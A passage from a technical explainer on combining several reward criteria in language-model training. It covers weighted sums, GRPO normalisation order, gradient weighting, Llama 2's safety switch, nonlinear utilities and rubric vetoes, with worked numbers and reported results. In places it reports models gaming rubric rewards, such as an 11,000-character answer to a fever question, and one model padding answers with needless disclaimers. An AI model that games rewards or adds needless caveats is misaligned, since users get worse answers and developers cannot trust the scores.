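When the weights depend on the prompt, as in ArmoRM, they are still constant for any one prompt, so one can average that prompt's scores before or after weighting them. Across prompts, however, the average scores don't determine the average utility. Suppose the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are (0.2, 0.8) for a question about medication and (0.8, 0.2) for one about history. A policy that scores (0, 2) on medication and (2, 0) on history has a utility of 1.6 on both, while a policy with the reverse scores has a utility of 0.4 on both. Both policies average (1, 1), so no function of the overall average can distinguish them. The closest match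 in game theory is a separate game for each prompt, with a different linear utility in each.

### Two people with different weights

Linear utilities don't make people agree. Suppose response A scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while response B scores 2 and 4:

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | A: (4, 1) | B: (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 1.6 | 3.6 |
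| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The first person prefers A and the second prefers B. In a game, both would act on their own weights. A reward model has only one set, and someone has to choose it before training starts. An even compromise favours B, and A comes out ahead only if helpfulness has a weight above 0.6. (A developer serving several people may add a second level of weights, over the people themselves.)

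Learning the weights from both people's choices gives a slightly different compromise. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own weighted sum. The first person scores A 1 point above B and picks it about 73% of the time. The second scores A 2 points below B and picks it about 12% of the time. If they make equally many comparisons, A wins about 43% of them, and a reward model fitted to these choices scores B 0.3 points above A. Averaging the two people's score differences would put B 0.5 points above A. The second person's strong preference counts for less than it should, because they already pick B about 88% of the time and a stronger preference could not raise that much.

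### Adding first or normalising first

So far a weight of 0.5 has meant 0.5. Whether it still does during training depends on how the training algorithm rescales the scores. Many developers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of responses to each prompt. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, comparing these with one another replaces the critic, a second network that older methods train to estimate how well the model usually does. Each response gets an advantage:

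A = (R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

A developer with several criteria can add the weighted scores and then normalise the total, as GRPO does, or normalise each criterion's scores within the group and then add them. MO-GRPO (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) and GDPO (Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) use the second method.

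Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights, but their standard deviations within a group are 2 and 0.5. Adding the scores before normalising gives a point of either the same weight. Dividing the total by its standard deviation then changes the overall scale but, as Hu and colleagues note, not the relative weights. Normalising each score before adding divides helpfulness by 2 and harmlessness by 0.5, so their effective weights are 0.5 and 2, a ratio of 1:4.

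Whether rewards are added or normalised first can determine whether training encourages or discourages a response. For example, a response might score 1 point above the group's average for helpfulness and 0.5 below it for harmlessness. Adding first gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the response becomes more likely. If normalising halves the helpfulness difference and doubles the harmlessness difference, normalising first gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the response becomes less likely.

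Each order treats the criteria equally in one sense. Adding first gives a point on either score the same value, while normalising first gives both scores the same influence, which Ichihara and colleagues measure by how closely each score correlates with the advantage. If the two scores in this example are unrelated, adding first gives correlations of 0.97 for helpfulness and 0.24 for harmlessness. Normalising first gives 0.71 for both, but makes a point of harmlessness worth more than a point of helpfulness.

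Value per point is what matters to a commuter, since the worth of an hour in euros doesn't depend on how much fares varied last week. The case for normalising is stronger with reward models because their units are arbitrary. *reward-lens* (2026) found that the scores of two responses typically differ by 4 to 10 points in one popular reward model and by 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM. If a developer added the two models' scores with equal weights, ArmoRM would have almost no effect.

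Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate from English, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more and dominated GRPO training. When a Llama model translated into Chinese, 69% of its outputs after GRPO training were not in Chinese, up from 15% before training. With MO-GRPO, the figure was 6%. Adding a large penalty for using the wrong language reduced it to about 1% for both methods, so much of the problem came from a readability score that rewarded easy text in any language. The researchers also warn that giving criteria equal influence may be wrong when some matter more than others, as with safety and style.

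### What normalising throws away

Liu and colleagues have a different objection to adding the scores before computing advantages. Suppose a group has two responses, each marked pass or fail on two criteria. If the first fails both and the second passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second passes both, although the improvement is twice as large. This is a flaw for a developer whose utility is the sum, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation fixes it exactly. But when Liu and colleagues tried this while training a small Qwen model to call software tools, 0% of its outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76% with GRPO and 81% with GDPO.

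They also criticise GRPO for giving responses with the same total the same advantage, as does *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions. But a weighted-sum utility function should treat such responses as equally good. For example, if one of four responses passes only the first criterion, two pass only the second, and one passes neither, the first three all have a total of 1. Normalising each criterion before adding them gives the response with the rarer success 0.63 and the next two 0.37. That may help a model learn something difficult, but it departs from the utility function the developer wrote.

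Normalising first can also discard the size of a difference. Suppose the model only ever gives response A, which scores 4 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, or response B, which scores 2 and 4. A leads by 2 on helpfulness and B by 3 on harmlessness. Within any group that contains both, normalising makes these two gaps equal, so the criterion with the larger weight decides which response is favoured. With weights (0.55, 0.45), adding first favours B by 2.9 to 2.65, while normalising first favours A.

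The results so far don't clearly favour one order. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling tests, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% for the smaller model and from 39.2% to 40.9% for the larger. In Hu and colleagues' comparison on four coding benchmarks, the two methods' average scores differed by no more than 0.2 points for three models, and GDPO scored 1.6 points higher for the largest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons with training logs, reports that none of four GDPO variants beat the existing method, and attributes this to normalisation diluting the signal from correctness. That evidence is weak, because one of the four variants ran out of memory and another was unstable.

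Even without any rescaling problem, weights can be poor predictors of behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with a weight of 1 on correctness. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, and the model learned to do it first under every weighting. Rewarding short answers only if they were also correct worked better. Under GDPO, this raised accuracy on the competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, though overlong answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. However, this reward is not a weighted sum of the original scores, because the reward for length depends on correctness.

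### Weights that move during training

A player's utility function stays the same whatever strategy the player adopts. With separate normalisation, the effective weights depend on the policy. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that if one treats the standard deviations as constant during an update, GDPO follows the gradient of

E_x[ Σ_k (w_k / σ_k(x)) · E_y[r_k(x, y)] ],

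where σ_k(x) is the standard deviation of criterion k among the responses to prompt x. The deviations come from the model's own responses, so they change as it learns. Suppose the model in the earlier example becomes more consistent on harmlessness and the standard deviation there falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The effective ratio goes from 1:4 to 1:20. If all the responses then get the same harmlessness score, the criterion contributes nothing for that prompt.

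The formula is still linear within each update, so ESR and SER still agree there. Over a whole training run, however, the developer isn't maximising any single weighted sum. The effect is small for pass/fail scores. The standard deviation of four such scores is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four are the same.

Ichihara and colleagues tested a simple way to keep the weights fixed. They measured each score's mean and standard deviation on a separate dataset beforehand and used those values throughout. This worked about as well as MO-GRPO at preventing the model from over-optimizing for readability. But these values vary between datasets, so those measured on one may not suit another.

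Other developers change the weights on purpose. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a system that suggests further edits to a picture. It normalises five rewards separately and adjusts the weights on length and diversity after each batch. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adjusts weights according to how far the model has already mastered each criterion. (A nonlinear utility of the average scores also implies weights that change, but there the developer has chosen the function they come from.)

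Stated and effective weights also differ when criteria rise and fall together. If accurate answers tend to be well formatted, rewarding both counts the shared part twice. Olaleye and colleagues tried removing the overlap before applying the weights, and found that this can turn a positive weight negative. With stated weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the smaller weight turns negative once the correlation between the two scores exceeds 0.55. In one maths experiment the correlation was about 0.98, which made the effective weights on the normalised scores 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format. The format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training, despite its positive stated weight.

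### Weighting gradients instead of scores

One can also combine the criteria after working out how each would change the model. The gradient for a criterion is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to raise that criterion's average score fastest, and its length is how fast the score would rise. An existing method, MGDA, finds the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest length. If some direction improves every criterion, following this average improves them all, generally at the same rate.

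Li and colleagues consider equal rates a weakness, because a criterion that has nearly reached its best slows one with plenty of room to improve. Their method, Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p, then finds the shortest mixture of the rescaled gradients. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is three times as long as the harmlessness gradient and the two are at right angles. MGDA weights the original helpfulness and harmlessness gradients in the ratio 1:9, and both scores rise equally fast. GAPO with p = 1 gives a ratio of 1:3, and helpfulness rises three times as fast as harmlessness. With p = 2 the ratio is 1:1, which in this case is the same as adding the scores with equal weights.

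They tested GAPO on Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The scores on one of their two datasets were:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on both criteria. But GAPO computes its weights from the gradients, without using anyone's judgment of how much helpfulness is worth. Like a Pareto–Nash equilibrium, the method leaves out the utility function. A variant called P-GAPO partly restores it by letting a user supply weights, which it applies to gradients scaled to the same length. In the example above, a user weight of 0.5 on each criterion would again give effective weights of 1:3, and this ratio would change as the gradients changed.

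### When one score falls as the total rises

A weighted sum can go up while one of its parts goes down. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) studied how often this happens, using nine weighting methods, six datasets and nine models. The methods included fixed weights, changing weights and gradient-based methods such as MGDA. Lu and Jiang count a run as showing interference if one criterion falls below its peak by more than 15% of its range while another improves.

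On a set of maths problems scored for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the score that declined. Eighteen of those runs used two versions of Qwen2.5. With the newer Qwen3 model, most methods improved all three scores. Similar declines occurred elsewhere. In a summarisation task, the average summary shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and its coverage of the article fell from 0.24 to 0.05, while its faithfulness improved.

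To explain the pattern, Lu and Jiang derive a rule for small training steps. A step of size η that raises the combined score R changes the average score on criterion k by approximately

η · E_x[Cov_y(r_k, R)].

A criterion improves if responses with a high total also tend to do well on it. Suppose again that helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights, standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and a correlation of −0.5. Their covariance is then −0.5. Harmlessness has a variance of 0.25, so its covariance with the total is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and it gets worse despite its positive weight. Normalising the scores first changes this covariance to 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so harmlessness improves. With two equally weighted criteria, normalising first makes both covariances positive unless the scores are perfectly negatively correlated, which is a better argument for normalising than the one about ties.

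The rule explains some of the declines. In an instruction-following task, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness fell by 0.04 while compliance with the instructions rose by 0.19. But on the maths problems, accuracy had a negative covariance with the total on fewer than 1% of prompts, and with fixed weights it still dropped from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36. Training on accuracy alone ended with an accuracy of 0.54, so most of the loss came from adding the other criteria. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can also get stuck near policies that do well on the easy criteria, depending on the model.

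Clarity rose by 0.96 in the runs where accuracy fell, and someone who valued the scores by the stated weights would accept that exchange. In utility theory, then, the fall in accuracy is not necessarily a mistake. If the developer is unhappy with the exchange, the weights did not match their preferences.

Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, raises a criterion's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, the weight on accuracy grew to 74% of the total. Final accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.44, and conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. Accuracy's covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. A schedule fixed in advance might have worked as well.

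## Nonlinear scoring of each response

A weighted sum lets a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another, however bad it is. If helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 1, a response that scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness gets a total of 2, the same as a response that scores 1 on each. A developer who wants to score these responses differently can apply a nonlinear utility function to each response's criterion scores, then train the model to maximise the average utility.

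Scoring each response this way is ESR, E[u(r(x, y))]. It is easy to carry out because the developer only has to compute u for each response and give that number to the training algorithm as the reward. The problem becomes a trade-off game with one player, in which each prompt has a list of possible responses and each response has a utility. The formula for the best policy still holds with u in place of r, so a best policy always exists, however odd the utility function is.

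Without the KL penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest utility, so rescaling u doesn't change the policy as long as the responses stay in the same order. The penalty makes the shape of u matter too, because the shape then determines how much more likely a better response becomes.

A nonlinear function can rank a response first when no weighted sum would. Suppose a model has three answers, which score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.9, 1.9). If the weights add up to one, the better of the first two always gets at least 2, so the balanced answer never ranks first. If utility is the lower of the two scores, the balanced answer gets 1.9 and the others get 0. *C-MORAL* (2026), a method for designing molecules with language models, uses a geometric mean or a smoothed minimum. It explains that a model trained on a plain average can maximise one easy property of a molecule while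 ruining another.

### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta used a nonlinear rule to train its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), one reward model scored each response for safety and another scored it for helpfulness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. Meta then converted the result back to the Bradley–Terry scale and standardised it to balance it against the KL penalty.

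On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it. If the same was true in training, nearly half of the unsafe responses to untagged prompts were rewarded for helpfulness alone.

The switch can also lower a response's combined score when its safety improves. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a combined score of 0.14. If its safety score rises to 0.16, its combined score drops to 0.05. This happens only to responses that score badly on both criteria, so it probably did little harm, but a utility function normally doesn't fall when one criterion improves.

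### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, proposed a smoother rule. They took the idea from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how people value a good such as bread. A little bread is worth a great deal to someone who is starving, and an extra loaf is worth almost nothing to someone with a full larder. Their Inada reward transformation changes a score r on one criterion as follows:

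IRT(r) = U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ

IRT(r) = b · (r − τ) if r ≤ τ

Here U(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln c when γ = 1. The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score. The slope b (β in the paper) sets how heavily to penalise scores below the threshold, and γ sets how quickly gains above it lose value. With τ = 0, b = 1 and γ = 0, the transformation leaves the score unchanged.

The researchers tried several settings and chose τ = 0, b = 2 and γ = 1, which doubles negative scores and replaces positive ones with ln(1 + r). They applied this to harmlessness and added the unchanged helpfulness score. In the example at the start of this section, the dangerous answer drops from 2 to −1, while the answer that scores 1 on each criterion drops only to 1.69. (Despite the name, the function does not meet the Inada conditions in full, since they require the slope to grow without limit as the good runs out.)

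With these settings, training also favours consistency. A model whose harmlessness score is 3 half the time and −3 the other half averages −2.3 after the transformation, while a model that always scores 0 averages 0. A weighted sum scores the two equally.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the method by training Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, once with the transformation and once with a plain sum of the two scores. A larger Gemma model then compared the two versions' answers. On harmlessness, 55% of the comparisons were ties, and the version trained with the transformation won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that were not ties. The version trained on the plain sum padded its answers with disclaimers, such as stating that it was not a doctor in response to a question about hot dog toppings.

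The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers tuned the transformation but gave the two scores equal weights in the plain sum. Different weights might have achieved some of the same gain. The logarithm seems to contribute little. With only the steeper slope for negative scores, the win rates were 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. With only the logarithm, the model became so evasive that it won 7% of the helpfulness comparisons that were not ties. This is hard to explain from the formula, since the logarithm never increases the reward for being more harmless. The results may therefore vary considerably between training runs.

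### Adding logarithms as a logical AND

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives an earlier transformation from the goal of training a model to answer as the original model would if only its good answers were kept. Keeping only good answers multiplies the probability of each response by its chance of being good. Training with a KL penalty multiplies it by exp(u/β). With β = 1, the two factors match if u is the logarithm of the chance that the response is good. Other values of β make the filter stricter or more lenient.

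It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of that is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)), so the utility is

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

When there are several criteria, a response should be good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the developer can transform each score and add the results, and the sum will act as a logical AND.

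Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, taken separately, while another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Each response's raw Bradley–Terry scores, measured from the reference, sum to about 4.4. But the first response has an 81% chance of being good on both criteria, and the second has a 45% chance. With β = 1, training on the transformed scores favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

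The transformation also limits the reward for improving responses that are already good. Suppose one response has a 99.9% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99% chance. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the first response's probability by a factor about ten times as large as the second's. With transformed scores, the factor is only 1% larger. Reward models can hardly distinguish two such responses, so the tenfold difference would mostly be amplified noise.

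Under the independence assumption, whether a rater finds a given response harmless is unrelated to whether they find it helpful. But some raters may be stricter overall than others. If half of them reject everything and the other half accept everything, a response has a 50% chance of being good on each criterion. Its chance of being good on both is also 50%, but the formula gives 25%.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with the best of nine weighted sums of helpfulness and harmlessness, a stronger baseline than an equal-weight sum. They counted a response as a success if a larger reward model, which they had not used in training, scored it above the original model's median on both criteria. The transformed scores did better at every level of divergence from the original model. They also did better when the researchers skipped training and picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 sampled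 answers. But this measure of success is close to what the transformation is designed to maximise, and a developer more willing to trade one criterion for the other might judge the results differently.

### Does the choice of function matter?

Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, tested a wider range of functions and found almost no difference between them. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, and Williams trained a separate preference model for each principle. The method, MORLAIF, combines the models' scores into one reward. Williams tried a weighted sum, the minimum, a softened minimum, a low quantile, the median, the geometric mean and an average with a penalty for disagreement among the scores.

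Williams trained a GPT-2-medium model with each function. In evaluations by GPT-4-Turbo, all of these models beat one trained with a single preference model, and the differences between the functions were indistinguishable from noise. Splitting the judgement into principles apparently helped much more than the choice of function for combining the scores.

One possible explanation is that several of the principles were strongly correlated. When one response scores higher on most principles, almost any sensible function will rank it higher too. Williams also measured overall preference, which might miss a rare but serious failure on one principle, the kind that taking the minimum score should prevent. GPT-2-medium was a small, old model in 2024, and a more capable one might have exploited the differences between the functions in more ways.

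Later evidence is mixed. In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) built a library of about ten nonlinear utility functions, each a small neural network whose output never falls when a score rises. They labelled each training response with the function under which it ranked highest relative to other responses, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the labelled examples. A user can then ask for a style of answer by putting a function's label in the prompt.

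Twelve volunteers compared the method's answers to five prompts with those of an existing method that puts target scores in the prompt, and preferred the new method's answers in 46 of 60 votes. Five prompts are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two methods differ in more than their utility functions. In a more direct test, replacing the nonlinear functions with linear ones gave somewhat worse but still strong results, so most of the benefit seems to come from other parts of the method.

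### Rubrics and vetoes

The choice of function has mattered more in recent work with rubrics, which are checklists. A judge model decides whether a response meets each item, and developers usually score the response by adding up the weights of the items it meets. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that this sum ignores how the items depend on one another. For example, a response that gets a diagnosis wrong can still earn points for explaining the treatment clearly.

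Many developers now cancel the reward for a response that fails certain items. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by a series of pass/fail checks against attempts to game the reward, so failing one check reduces the score to zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, cancels the credit for a response that makes a listed mistake.

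*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much the method of combination matters when the criteria stay the same. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions. They measured coverage, which is how much of a detailed rubric an answer satisfies, and appropriateness, which is how well it meets separate criteria written by physicians. A stronger model did the scoring. Some of the results, averaged over three training runs, were:

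| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same items, in groups that count only if every item holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, judged together with one score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with vetoes | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

With the weighted sum, the model learned to write answers about four times as long as before. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in text. Cutting the length of answers by 42% barely improved appropriateness.

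Grouping the items without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The differences between the other nonlinear rewards are too small to favour one over another, and partial credit did about as well as a strict veto. The evidence therefore supports scoring related items together, but doesn't show that they must be combined with a logical AND. None of the methods restored appropriateness to the original model's level. The group scores are still summed, so the model can still raise its reward by adding more material.

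The paper also explains how grouping changes the model's incentives. Under a weighted sum, a given improvement on one item always raises the expected reward by the same amount. In a group that counts only if every item holds, the increase is proportional to the chance that the other items hold. If the other two hold with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, improving the third raises the expected reward by 45% as much as it would if they were certain to hold. This discourages a model from satisfying only the easy items, but it also gives a model that nearly always fails a group little reason to improve on any one item.

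Strict rules can also give all the answers to a prompt the same reward, which leaves the training algorithm, GRPO, with no differences to learn from. When the researchers merged all the groups into one, this happened in about two thirds of the batches of answers to the same prompt.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found that transforming a judge's scores before adding them can make a large difference, even without vetoes. They trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each and varied only the transformation. The original model scored 43.3 on WritingBench, a test of writing quality. It scored 45.8 after training on raw scores, 48.5 when each score was passed through a sigmoid, and 52.2 when very high and very low scores were clipped.

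These results are compatible with Williams's because the conditions differ. A long rubric mixes easy and hard items, so a model trained on it has more to gain from exploiting a weighted sum than a small model trained on a dozen correlated scores.

### Scores without a zero

Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. If the scores are combined in a weighted sum, the constant shifts the value of every response to the prompt equally, and the best policy stays the same. If they are combined by a nonlinear function, the constant can shift the values by different amounts and change the best policy, so the choice of zero matters.

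If u = r₁ · r₂ and two responses score (1, 4) and (2, 3), the second wins by 6 to 4. Adding 10 to every score on the first criterion changes the scores to (11, 4) and (12, 3), and the first response then wins by 44 to 36. Both sets of scores fit the raters' choices equally well, so no amount of comparison data can determine which response is better. The minimum has the same problem, because the second response wins by 2 to 1 before the change and the first wins by 4 to 3 after it. Multiplying negative scores is worse, since a response that scores (−3, −3) gets 9 and beats both original responses.

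No other continuous rule avoids the problem. Suppose that adding constants to the criteria must never change how a rule ranks responses, and that two lists of scores, v and w, tie. Then the point halfway between them must tie with both. If going from v to the midpoint were an improvement, the identical step from the midpoint to w would be one too, and w would beat v. The same reasoning rules out a loss. Ties therefore run along straight lines, and adding constants shows that the lines are parallel, which is exactly how a weighted sum ranks responses. (A rule that ranks by harmlessness and uses helpfulness only to break ties also passes the test, but it is not continuous.)

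Payoffs such as money and minutes have a natural zero, so this problem does not arise in games. In a reward model, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A fixed threshold, like the zero in the Inada transformation or the 0.15 in Llama 2's rule, may then be strict on one prompt and lenient on another. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because a trained reward model's constants are not random. Meta set its threshold using labelled responses, and found that its reward models' scores agreed well with human ratings of single answers on a seven-point scale. The Inada experiment also produced gains with a threshold of zero on every prompt.

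The log-sigmoid transformation avoids the problem by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Any constant appears in both scores and cancels. When Wang and colleagues left out this step, training for helpfulness went worse than with raw scores. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the formula for the best policy predicts.

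The developer still has to choose the reference, and the choice can change which response wins. In the example above, if the reference response scores (0, 0), the log-sigmoid utilities of (1, 4) and (2, 3) are −0.33 and −0.18, so the second response wins. If the reference scores (−10, 0) instead, both responses are so far above it on the first criterion that only the second criterion matters, and the first response wins with a utility of −0.02 against −0.05.

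This is still an improvement, because a person can give reasons for choosing a reference response. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as references. A refusal would be a poor standard of helpfulness, so for that criterion they used a high percentile of the original model's own scores for each prompt. They also suggest shifting the balance between criteria by changing the references rather than adding weights. The reference is therefore part of the utility function, and someone has to decide whose standard of a good enough answer to use.

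Another solution is to collect judgements that have a zero, such as a judge's verdict on whether a response meets a rubric item. A score of 0 then means that the response does not meet the item, whatever the other responses are like. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such verdicts can show which of two responses is better, but they can't be recovered from that preference alone. *Focal Reward* (2026) proves that the differences between responses' scores cannot show how close a model is to fully satisfying a criterion, so its method also uses the judge's absolute scores. Vetoes therefore make more sense with rubrics than with Bradley–Terry scores.

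A score's zero point can have a clear meaning and still be badly placed for the sigmoid. Fan and colleagues measure how much more likely the judge is to answer "yes" than "no" when asked whether a response meets a criterion, so at zero the judge is equally likely to give either answer. But in one batch from a cautious judge, most scores were negative, and the sigmoid mapped 18 of 24 to values below 0.3, with little difference between them. Fan and colleagues' clipping method sets its upper and lower limits separately for each batch, so the utility of a response depends on the model's other responses, as it does with separate normalisation in GRPO.

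Rescaling the criteria with labelled data did not help either. Fan and colleagues rescaled each criterion so that failing responses averaged 0 and passing responses averaged 1, but the share of batches they ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. On criteria where the judge barely separated good responses from bad, the rescaling magnified the judge's errors.

Other methods set their zero point from the data. Cheng and colleagues rescale each score to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest results so far. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective learning, uses a function that measures how far a result falls short of an ideal point. The ideal point is unknown in advance, so the method updates an estimate of it during training. In both cases, a new extreme result can change the utility function even though nobody's preferences have changed.

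### When criteria add up over several steps

In ordinary RLHF, a reward model scores a complete response, so all the criterion scores are given at once. An agent on a long task may instead receive scores step by step. If the utility u depends on the total for each criterion, the objective is E[u(r₁ + … + r_T)], where r_t is the list of scores from step t.

Suppose an agent takes two steps and u multiplies its totals on two criteria. The first step yields (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability, and at the second step the agent chooses between the same two rewards. An agent that knows what it received first picks the other reward, ends with (2, 2) and gets a utility of 4 every time. An agent that doesn't know ends with (2, 2) only half the time and gets a utility of 2 on average. If u were a weighted sum, this knowledge would be useless, because each reward would add the same utility whatever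 came before.

The reduction to a trade-off game still works if the developer treats the whole task as one outcome and gives it a single score at the end. Applying u to each step and adding up the results would not work, because every step in the example has a utility of zero. With a single final score, the agent's policy has to depend on the running totals as well as the current situation. For example, gaining (2, 0) adds 4 to the utility if the agent already has (0, 2), but adds nothing if it has (2, 0). Many standard algorithms estimate future reward from the current situation alone, which is not enough here.

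In *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in teams whose members share the same rewards and utility function. In their example, power plants must supply every district of a city each day. To decide which district to supply next, each plant would need to know what all the plants have delivered so far, which it may not be able to observe.

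They adapted an existing algorithm, Expected Utility Policy Gradient, which gives the running total to a single agent. Their first version gives every agent the team's total, but that information may be unavailable after training. In a second version, the agents share what each has gathered and use this to estimate the team's total. Its results came close to the first version's.

A language model is better placed than a power plant, because its earlier actions are usually in the text it is reading. But it does not see the scores, so it must infer from the text which criteria it has neglected. That becomes harder if it loses part of the text or shares the task with other agents.

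*RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, scores the whole task with a rubric. The judge looks at everything the agent did and gives a penalty score for any part of the rubric where the agent broke a strict rule. This treats the task as one long response, so the utility applies to the right total. The drawback is that the training algorithm gets a single number for many steps and has to determine which steps led to it.

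## Nonlinear scoring of a policy's average results

A developer whose model answers millions of questions may care less about any one response than about the model's overall record. For example, a company might track average helpfulness and average harmlessness and want neither to fall behind. The matching objective applies the utility function to the policy's average scores, which is SER:

u(E[r(x, y)]) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

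Training on a nonlinear score of a policy's average results is harder than training on a utility for each response. The developer can't compute a utility for a single response and pass it to the training algorithm, because the response's value depends on the other responses it will be averaged with.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, each scored for helpfulness and safety. Answer A is very helpful but unsafe (4, 0), answer B is a refusal (0, 4), and answer C is cautious and mediocre (1.5, 1.5). Utility is the product of the two scores, the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, and β = 1. Under ESR, C has a utility of 2.25 and the others have 0, so the trained model gives C about 83% of the time. Under SER, it gives C 6.5% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B.

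### The best policy still follows a weighted sum

A short calculation explains the second figure. Let μ be the policy's average scores, and let ∇u(μ) be the list of u's slopes at μ, one for each criterion. Now move a small amount of probability, ε, from a response y′ to another response y to the same prompt. The utility changes by about

ε · ∇u(μ) · (r(y) − r(y′)),

and the penalty changes by about

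ε · β · [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))].

At the best policy no such move helps in either direction, so the two changes are equal for every pair of responses. Solving for the policy gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(∇u(μ*) · r(x, y)/β),

where μ* is the average score vector of π* itself. This is the formula for training on a weighted sum, with the slopes of u as the weights. A developer who somehow knew those weights in advance could train on the weighted sum and get the same policy.

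For a product of two scores, the slope for each criterion is the average score on the other one. In the example, both averages turn out to be about 1.97, so both weights are 1.97 too:

| Answer | Utility of the answer | Share under ESR | Implied weighted score | Share under SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (4, 0) | 0 | 8.7% | 7.87 | 46.7% |
| B: (0, 4) | 0 | 8.7% | 7.87 | 46.7% |
| C: (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | 82.6% | 5.90 | 6.5% |

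C loses because its scores add up to 3 while the others add up to 4. The utility function favours balance, as intended, but only in the average scores. A user who asks one question has a more than nine in ten chance of getting an answer from the SER model that fails completely on one criterion.

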